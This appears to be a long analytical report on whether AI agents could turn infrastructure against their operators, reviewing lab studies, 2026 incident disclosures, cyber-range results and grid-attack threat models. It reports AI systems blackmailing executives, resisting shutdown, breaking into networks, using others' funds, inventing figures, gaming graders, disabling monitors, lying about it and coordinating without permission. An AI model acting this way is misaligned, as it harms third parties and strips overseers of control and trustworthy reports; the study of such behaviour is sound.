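An accident count also means little without a denominator, such as hours of operation or decisions made. Suppose one control system has had three serious failures in 300 years of combined use, and a newer one has had one in 20 years. The newer system has had fewer failures, but its failure rate is five times as high. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war, with some 60 Patriot units deployed, so the batteries had probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even a tiny error rate could kill people. Driverless cars are easier to judge because companies record their mileage. Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. No comparable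 public figure exists for AI that advises control rooms or selects military targets.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. These accidents show how safeguards and recovery can fail, but they don't make it any more likely that an AI would have a goal opposed to humans.

The absence of a rebellion in these cases is also weak evidence, because every system involved was too narrow to plan one. General-purpose agents might be able to plan one, but they have controlled physical equipment too rarely and too briefly to have their own accident record.

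## How AI agents behave when given power: laboratory tests and reported incidents

Lacking an accident record, researchers have put general-purpose agents into invented situations where disobeying people would help them finish a task or stay switched on. Since the summer of 2026, developers have also published real cases, most of them from OpenAI. Some models disobeyed often in the tests, though clearer instructions usually reduced this sharply. In the real cases, the agents' behavior looks more like refusing to give up on a task than turning against people.

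### Blackmail and a locked server room

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at fictional companies and let them send messages without approval. In the best-known version, the model could work out from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

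In another version, which was closer to a test of infrastructure control, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the set-up was extremely contrived.

The control runs are more informative than the headline rates. The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the company intended to replace the model. Either a goal conflict or a planned replacement could produce misbehaviour on its own, and misbehaviour almost disappeared when both were absent. The plot was equally artificial in every run, so its artificiality can't explain the difference. Instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the misbehaviour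 but didn't end it.

Critics objected that the dilemmas left the model few options besides failing or doing harm, and that placing the affair next to the shutdown strongly suggested blackmail. Lynch and colleagues conceded both points and said they knew of no case of such behavior in real use. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared this area of research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls.

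Role-play is another possible explanation, since a model trained on fiction might be continuing the story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. If it had only been playing the part the testers wanted, the second figure should have been at least as high. The result doesn't rule out role-play, because a model can treat a story as real while continuing it. The distinction would matter little to an operator, since the actions of an agent connected to real controls would have effects even if it was acting out a story.

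### Tests of resistance to shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to test more directly whether they resist shutdown. Each model worked through maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

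Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of trials when they were told to finish the problems but not told to allow the shutdown. When they were asked to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when told that this instruction took priority over everything else.

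Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the remaining resistance came from confusion. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep calling the command, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system, although a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more. However, Palisade found some evidence to the contrary, because the models it tested resisted more often when told that they would never run again.

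Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. These are good reasons not to treat 88–95% as a general rate of disobedience. But unclear instructions are common in real workplaces. An engineer who disconnects an agent during a storm may not have time to explain why, or to say which earlier instructions no longer apply.

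Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A power company would probably put its permanent safety rules there. If this pattern held in a control room, the model would be less likely to obey the company's most important rule because of where the company had put it.

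### A robot dog with an off switch

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* extends the test to a physical robot. A language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room and received images from its camera. Pressing a button would shut the robot down on its next action. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model took steps to prevent the shutdown, such as changing the robot's code, in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

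Ten trials are too few to show that the real robot was safer than the simulated one. It resisted shutdown in three of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Palisade Research reports that an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2 of 100 simulated trials. This is a large improvement, but 2% is still a high failure rate for an off switch. If the same rate held for real robots, a company that shut down 500 every night would expect about ten to resist each time.

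The model could resist only because it could change the code that handled the shutdown. A switch that cut the power directly would have worked however the model reacted. The experiment therefore tested a poor design as well as a model, and it shows what an agent may do with that kind of access.

Published tests on simulated power grids mostly don't measure whether an AI agent will give up control. Argonne's work with GridMind, for example, tested whether language models could coordinate engineering tools correctly, but gave them no reason to defy an operator. An agent could do very well on such a test and still resist shutdown. A better test would give an agent a realistic grid, an urgent job and an order to hand back control before it had finished.

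### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Military simulations give models far more power, though none of it is real. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. They compared five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

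That study had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues later compared OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed considerably on individual actions, which matters because one unusual action could start a war.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a study published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models never chose any of the several forms of concession or surrender available to them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

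The deadline's effect is the most useful of these findings because it suggests that a model's restraint in a calm test may not last in a real crisis. The models led a state in a conflict, as Payne had asked, and nothing in the games resembled Skynet's rebellion. The games involved no real cities, and no generals or allies could refuse the models' orders. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the danger of following an AI's bad military advice than about whether an AI would turn on its own side.

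### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious published case of agents acting against their developer's wishes began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

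The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customers were not affected. The research nonprofit METR later investigated. It found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attacks, according to Semafor.

The agents were looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy this check, although OpenAI's version of the program didn't include it.

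OpenAI blames training that rewarded some complex forms of cheating, and agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks, learned to communicate without permission and adopted each other's goals. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Requiring approval for actions in a control room would do little good if an agent accepted that approval from another agent.

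Some agents refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical, and a few took destructive action of their own to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of closely related models behaved very differently in the same situation. This makes a unified rebellion less likely, but it also makes one copy's good behaviour weak evidence that another copy will behave well.

OpenAI later measured how often its models would try to compromise infrastructure in this test. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A rare behaviour can still appear when a company runs enough agents for long enough.

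Anthropic has also admitted that its models escaped a testing environment. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic largely blamed operational mistakes that gave agents online access, as well as tasks that were too hard or impossible.

### Medicare, a stranger's wallet and silenced alerts

In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files in the June breach (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Other government systems might also have been affected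 (The Queenslander, *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website*, 2026).

Officials were especially angry that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, but the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports under the company's voluntary disclosure scheme.

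| What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|
| Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked it | Unauthorised access to a public body's data |
| Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it | Unauthorised use of someone else's funds |
| Failed to find earnings figures, even after using exposed credentials without permission, then invented them | False information presented as fact |
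| Tried to upload fraudulent reports while grading an evaluation | Risk of a misleading test result |
| Wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints | No outside harm reported |

OpenAI described the model that took the hospital data as "highly persistent". In its written reasoning, the model questioned several times whether its actions were ethical, but it went ahead anyway. The agent that used the wallet also questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned". In both cases the model raised a possible objection before it acted, so a better explanation of the rules might not have stopped it. Forlini also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that scoring programs had probably rewarded earlier cheating because they failed to detect it.

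Two cases from October bear most directly on whether safeguards would work. On 3 October an agent repairing software turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team because it had misapplied an earlier instruction, given for a different job, not to send messages. In a case discovered three days later, an agent removed a monitor from a program it was moving to a new system, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports both cases. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

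OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a model that deleted users' files and whole operational databases without consent. The OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the deletions to both malfunction and misalignment.

### Laboratory rates and field counts

Researchers can report percentages from experiments because they control how many times they run a scenario. Reports of real cases, like those of most of the accidents, don't give a total to divide by, so OpenAI's count of 27 notes urging its future Astra model to reject its constraints can't be turned into a rate. A company that searches harder will also find more cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 24 cases from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's own documents about its models. This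 probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave.

Laboratory researchers choose situations that make misbehaviour likely, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI's disclosures may undercount incidents, because they are voluntary and the company may not know about every case. The rate of misbehaviour in daily use is therefore unknown, although it is probably far below the rates in the blackmail test.

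Laboratory tests and reported incidents agree more closely on what triggers the behaviour. Agents misbehaved when an obstacle kept them from completing an assigned task, whether that was a shutdown notice, a blocked website or a test they couldn't solve. The reported incidents also show agents acting in groups, which early experiments, such as tests of one agent in a simulated office, could not reveal. In September 2026 researchers found 18,000 posts that OpenAI agents had left on an obscure German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The agents were working on a timed research task, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026).

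On Stix and colleagues' scale, most of these incidents would count as "deviation", meaning they caused some harm or inconvenience but were relatively easy to contain. None of these agents controlled a power station or a weapon. Machine reports that in the same period, human saboteurs in Germany, acting without AI, knocked 4,200 megawatts of generation offline at a substation near Cologne. The wider supply remained stable.

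### Opposed goals and over-persistence

An agent with an opposed goal has an aim its operators don't share and would pursue it across many different tasks, while an over-persistent agent tries to finish its assigned task and treats its operators' limits as obstacles. Most of the evidence fits over-persistence better. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, the agent with the wallet was trying to complete its task, and clear permission to stop greatly reduced resistance in the shutdown experiments.

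Some of the evidence is harder to explain as agents only trying to finish their tasks. OpenAI found "many" notes from a model instructing its future self to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour from its overseers. Concealment can help an agent finish one task, but advice to later copies goes beyond that. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents also stopped their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. This behaviour developed from an ordinary assignment to solve a test, and it is close to what the power-seeking argument predicts.

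In the notes that sound most like Skynet, the model wrote that it should "feel no obligation to be subservient" and should see its users as equals. Forlini reports that an OpenAI researcher considered these notes relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. The language closely resembles prompts people write to persuade chatbots to ignore their rules, so the model may have been imitating text from its training. But a later copy that followed the notes would behave differently even if the earlier copy had only been imitating.

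The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that over-persistence is not a lesser problem. In thezvi's view, a model shows the most classic alignment failure when it gets around its restrictions to finish a task and its user obviously wouldn't want this. That fits the power-seeking argument, which doesn't require the AI to be hostile.

Over-persistence seems easier to reduce. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has also started to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. This should work on an agent that is only trying to complete its task, because stopping now counts as success, but an agent with a goal of its own might learn to stop during training and then carry on elsewhere.

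### Persistence with real equipment

An agent's reason for causing a blackout matters mainly for how engineers respond. If the agent was pursuing its task too persistently, they could probably stop it by cancelling the task or changing its instructions, provided it hadn't already blocked their access. Those measures might fail against an agent whose goal conflicted with theirs, because it could agree to the new instructions and wait for another chance.

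A Skynet scenario doesn't strictly require the second kind of agent. A company might tell an agent to keep every district supplied with power during a heatwave. If demand exceeds supply, and the engineers decide to black out one district to save the rest, an agent that won't give up could treat their order as a threat to its task and lock them out of the controls. It would then be using infrastructure against its operators and resisting being stopped, even though its only goal was the one they had given it. An opposed goal, the first link in the chain, can therefore form in the middle of a job and may last only as long as the job.

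Agents are most likely to overstep their limits in emergencies, which make ordinary tasks impossible. As an invented example, suppose an agent handles 1,000 grid requests a day and oversteps its limits in 2% of the requests it can't fulfil. If one request in 1,000 is impossible on a normal day, it will overstep about once every 50 days. If a storm makes one in ten impossible, it will overstep about twice a day. A company that tested this agent only in good weather would see very little of the problem.

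Mistakes with physical equipment are also harder to undo. A company can restore a deleted database if it has kept a backup, but if an agent switches a power line back on while someone is repairing it, the shock could kill the worker. The software agents in the published cases often tried one approach after another until something worked, and on a power grid the first few failed attempts could cause lasting damage.

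## Whether AI could seize control it was never given: hacking tests and threat studies

A power company can refuse to connect an AI agent to its equipment, but an agent that is good enough at hacking may be able to connect itself. Nobody gave OpenAI's test agents access to Hugging Face's servers. An AI system's chance of gaining access to infrastructure therefore depends partly on how well it can break into networks, which researchers can measure far more directly than its goals.

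### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that a newer version did better the following month.

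The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. Despite its name, it simulates a research company's office network and has no power equipment to control. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path deliberately left for models to find. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no advice on how to do it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

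| Range | Model | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
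| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

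The models had several advantages. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, and no security staff were watching the network. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The router mistake makes the result weaker evidence that the models could get in from outside. But real networks also contain plenty of mistakes, and finding them is much of what a hacker does.

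The missing safeguards matter a great deal for crime, because most criminals have to use the public version of a model. They matter less for a Skynet scenario, because a new model is likely to run with the fewest restrictions on its developer's test systems, like the ones the Hugging Face attack came from. Safeguards are also hard to enforce on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the open models it tested in mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027.

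A model with a perfect score on one range can still fail against other targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories.

### Defenders and second attempts

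The institute's earlier ranges had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody to respond. This makes a big difference to how we should read a success rate of, say, 30%. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker locked out for good. If the attacker can keep trying and each attempt is independent, its chance of eventually getting in is

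p / (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d))

If p is 30% and there are no defenders, so that d is zero, the attacker always gets in eventually. If defenders catch half of the failed attempts, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to 46%, and if they catch nine in ten, it falls to 32%. A test range without defenders can be used to estimate p but not d. In practice d varies widely, since some companies watch their networks around the clock, while OpenAI took months to discover some of its own agents' break-ins.

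Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in a real company. Cloud services might have made the attack harder, but forgotten old machines often make attacks easier, so it's unclear whether the simplified network was easier or harder to attack than a real one. The institute also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so solving a task doesn't always prove that a model has the skill the task was meant to measure.

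These tests show what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. To seize control on its own, an AI system would also need a reason to attack.

### Power and water systems

Attackers who want to reach a company's machinery often break into its office computers first, at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, and then work down towards the controllers. The institute's Cooling Tower range tests this whole route. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part and failed, so its run showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the range.

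In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten models plan attacks on industrial systems, including those that monitor water treatment. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests asked for a complete attack plan. The models received information about a target and had to work out how to reach a given objective. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, below the 36.2% achieved by the best foreign open-weight model.

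Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores came from less skill or stronger refusals. The company sells security products for industrial plants and benefits from alarm about the plants' security. It also tested only whether models could plan attacks, not whether they could carry them out. A model that can describe a good attack on a pumping station may still fail if the pump is a different make than expected or the password has changed.

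Sabin notes that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. An AI agent that kept trying to break into a water plant could stop it without gaining control of it. This sensitivity also makes operators slow to test and upgrade their systems, which gives attackers more time to use a known flaw.

People are already attacking these systems, in some cases with help from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* reports that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026 and that attackers hit more than 100 American water facilities the same month. In August, CISA warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against equipment common in water, energy and chemical plants. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes attackers using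 AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. It also finds that AI helps defenders spot flaws in code and search network traffic. All of these attacks are hijacks by people, but they are evidence that outsiders can reach the equipment, as a hostile AI would also have to.

### A $100 billion blackout

Disabling a country would take far more than shutting one plant. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage, its threshold for a catastrophic attack. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

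A blackout that left 100 million people without power for seven days would total 700 million person-days. In December 2015, in the first blackout known to result from hacking, attackers cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours, or at most 56,000 customer-days. The larger blackout would be about 12,000 times the size, or rather less if we allow for several people in each household. An older study, Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, describes a scenario of similar scale from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, in which hackers cut off power to 93 million Americans at a cost of $243 billion.

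GovAI examined two ways to attack the grid. Attackers could physically damage equipment that is hard to replace, or they could start a cascading failure and then keep the grid from recovering. The main constraint on both seemed to be the ability to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than one technical obstacle that AI might suddenly remove.

Even a leading state might aim much lower. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a top-tier group's attack on a large American grid operator, in which about 1 million customers lose power. The attackers want to do billions of dollars of damage without provoking all-out retaliation, so the smaller figure reflects restraint as well as difficulty. GovAI also expects fear of retaliation or escalation to hold states back outside an active conflict. That fear is less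 likely to restrain a misaligned AI, which has no cities for anyone to threaten, although it might itself need the grid.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor threshold for requiring expensive precautions, partly because an AI that let unskilled people cause that much damage would probably pose worse dangers in other areas. It considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage "qualitatively easier" and a more useful threshold. The 2003 Northeast blackout supports that judgement, because it cost the United States up to $10 billion without any attacker. A Skynet scenario confined to one city could cause even less damage.

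### Hundreds of targets, hundreds of agents

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks and that frontier AI is removing that limit. The Zero Energy prices are consistent with this argument. At $168 each, breaking into 300 networks would cost about $50,000. If real, defended utilities cost a hundred times as much to break into, the total would be about $5 million, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford.

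Coordination may also be less of an obstacle than it was, since hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic reports that each of the security incidents with its own models involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done.

Using more agents doesn't solve every problem an attacker has. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into one network 12 times, but a national blackout would require control of many networks with different equipment, suppliers and layouts. An agent would have to learn what each breaker feeds and how the grid responds when that breaker opens. Stolen documents contain only part of this information, because some of it is known only to the people who work there.

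The attack would also have to stay secret until it was ready. Suppose it needs footholds in 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of discovering the intruder, and that one discovery alerts everyone. The chance of remaining hidden everywhere is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each company has a 5% chance, this falls to about 0.6%. Agents could improve the odds by working quickly, which leaves less time for discovery, and one company's warning may not reach or persuade the others. The agents would then have to keep the power off for days while engineers on site worked to restore it. AI has therefore eased GovAI's constraint much more by supplying labour than by helping with secrecy and local knowledge. The constraint probably still prevents most attackers from causing a week-long national blackout, but it protects a single city much less, because a handful of footholds might be enough there.

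### Devices that share an update channel

An attacker who controls one supplier could reach many operators without breaking into each separately, because they may depend on the same models and updates. In an example from Thapa and colleagues, an attacker corrupts a source that a control-room assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it, so the attacker doesn't have to operate a breaker directly.

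The most expensive cyberattack so far, NotPetya, spread this way. In 2017 Russian military hackers put the malware into an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. It halted the shipping company Maersk for a week and did more than $10 billion of damage, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. The damage reached GovAI's lower threshold without the use of AI or an attack on a grid. Updates can also spread failure without an attacker. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that flawed patches disrupted banks and airlines in November 2026.

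Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in a RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, that millions of robots, including driverless cars and drones, could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". A state, or an AI acting for itself, might exploit one flaw shared by many machines to give them all new instructions. In the paper's main scenario, hijacked robots and vehicles attack fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while others block the roads and railways that emergency crews would use. Repairs are slow because robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

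This is the closest a serious policy study comes to the film. But it is a scenario with no estimate of probability, and it assumes AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, as well as large numbers of agile, dexterous robots. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They recommend requiring set levels of security, banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities, and building robots for particular jobs, because a robot that can only vacuum floors is of little use even to an attacker who controls its updates.

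The fleets that exist today pose a smaller threat. If someone hijacked all of Kraken's home devices and they were on one grid, switching them off together would remove about 2,000 megawatts of demand. Northern Virginia's data centres removed almost twice that in July 2026, and the grid recovered within minutes. A smaller grid would suffer more, and an attacker could switch the devices on and off repeatedly, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A company can reduce the danger by sending each update to a small share of its devices first, provided it would notice a problem before updating the rest.

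AISI has also studied whether models attack suppliers without permission. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, which other programmers might then have built into their own software. It did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Agents also took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine AISI hacking test, and AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. The simulated rate can't be applied to everyday use, but together these findings mean that models sometimes show the motive to attack that is missing from most hacking tests.

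### Military cyber agents

A government could deliberately supply the motive. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states will build autonomous hacking agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. A small country might want an agent that retaliates even if its leaders are dead or cut off, a digital version of the Soviet Perimeter system. Dubber and Lazar expect such pressures to push states to use these agents before fully testing them.

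Their case for treating this as a catastrophic risk depends on a difference between software and hardware. They compare a tank or drone that escapes control to an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas software can copy itself and keep going. NotPetya had no ability to plan and no goal of its own, but it spread well beyond Ukraine and rebounded on its makers, hitting Russian companies that included the oil producer Rosneft.

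The comparison leaves out capable AI's need for a supply of expensive specialised chips. A large model can't copy itself onto a hacked thermostat or an ordinary office computer, so defenders could look for the few places able to run it and shut them down. An agent might get around this by using a smaller model, stealing access to a commercial one or taking over a data centre. Since the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, the last option is no longer far-fetched.

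When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that any state had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought such an agent would be weakest at deciding for itself what to do once inside a network. The models in the Zero Energy runs came closer to doing this, working for hours from a single objective, designing experiments and building their own tools. But they had a clear target and an unmistakable sign of success, which a military agent told to "disrupt the enemy's power supply" would lack. Such a vague order would let the agent choose targets its commanders never intended, including equipment that their own country shares.

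Dubber and Lazar propose keeping these agents out of the hands of rogue groups, researching ways to disable them, and giving essential services manual or analogue backups. A water company can install a backup such as a hand-operated valve without cooperation between rivals or knowledge of how the enemy's agent works, which the first two measures depend on.

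## What testing can and cannot prove

Hacking tests measure whether an AI system can do something, and one success proves that it can. Safety tests try to show that a system won't do something, which even a clean record can't fully prove. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the record is and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees a clean record can rule out any value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely, by convention less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

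(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and when p is small the solution is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a grid controller handles 3,000 test storms without a failure, the statistical rule of three lets the tester claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one storm in 1,000.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aircraft makers often have to keep catastrophic failures of a critical system below one per billion hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

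In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use an even stricter target from NASA's work on flight control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

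Fixing the faults found in testing brings smaller and smaller gains, because the common faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each repair can also add a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out.

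Equipment that acts rarely is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs about 16 months. They warn that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, so real tests would take longer. Even so, it is feasible to test a safety instrumented system that has to act a few times a year, unlike a controller that runs all day.

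### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars are the best-documented attempt to prove a learned system safe by operating it for a long time. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to that rate in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and found that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

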